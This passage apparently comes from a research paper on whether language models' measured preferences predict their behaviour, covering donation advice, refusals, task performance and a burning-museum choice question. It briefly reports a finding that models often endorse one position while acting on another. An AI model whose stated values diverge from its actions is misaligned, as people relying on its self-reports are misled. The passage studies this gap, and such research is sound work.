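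Other studies have found that models' preferences are more closely linked to some behaviours than to others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models often endorse one position and act on another, while Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Of these behaviours, we would most expect the fitted utilities to predict donation advice, because advising someone where to donate is close to choosing between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' question about the burning museum is even closer to such a choice, because the model only has to say which painting it would save.
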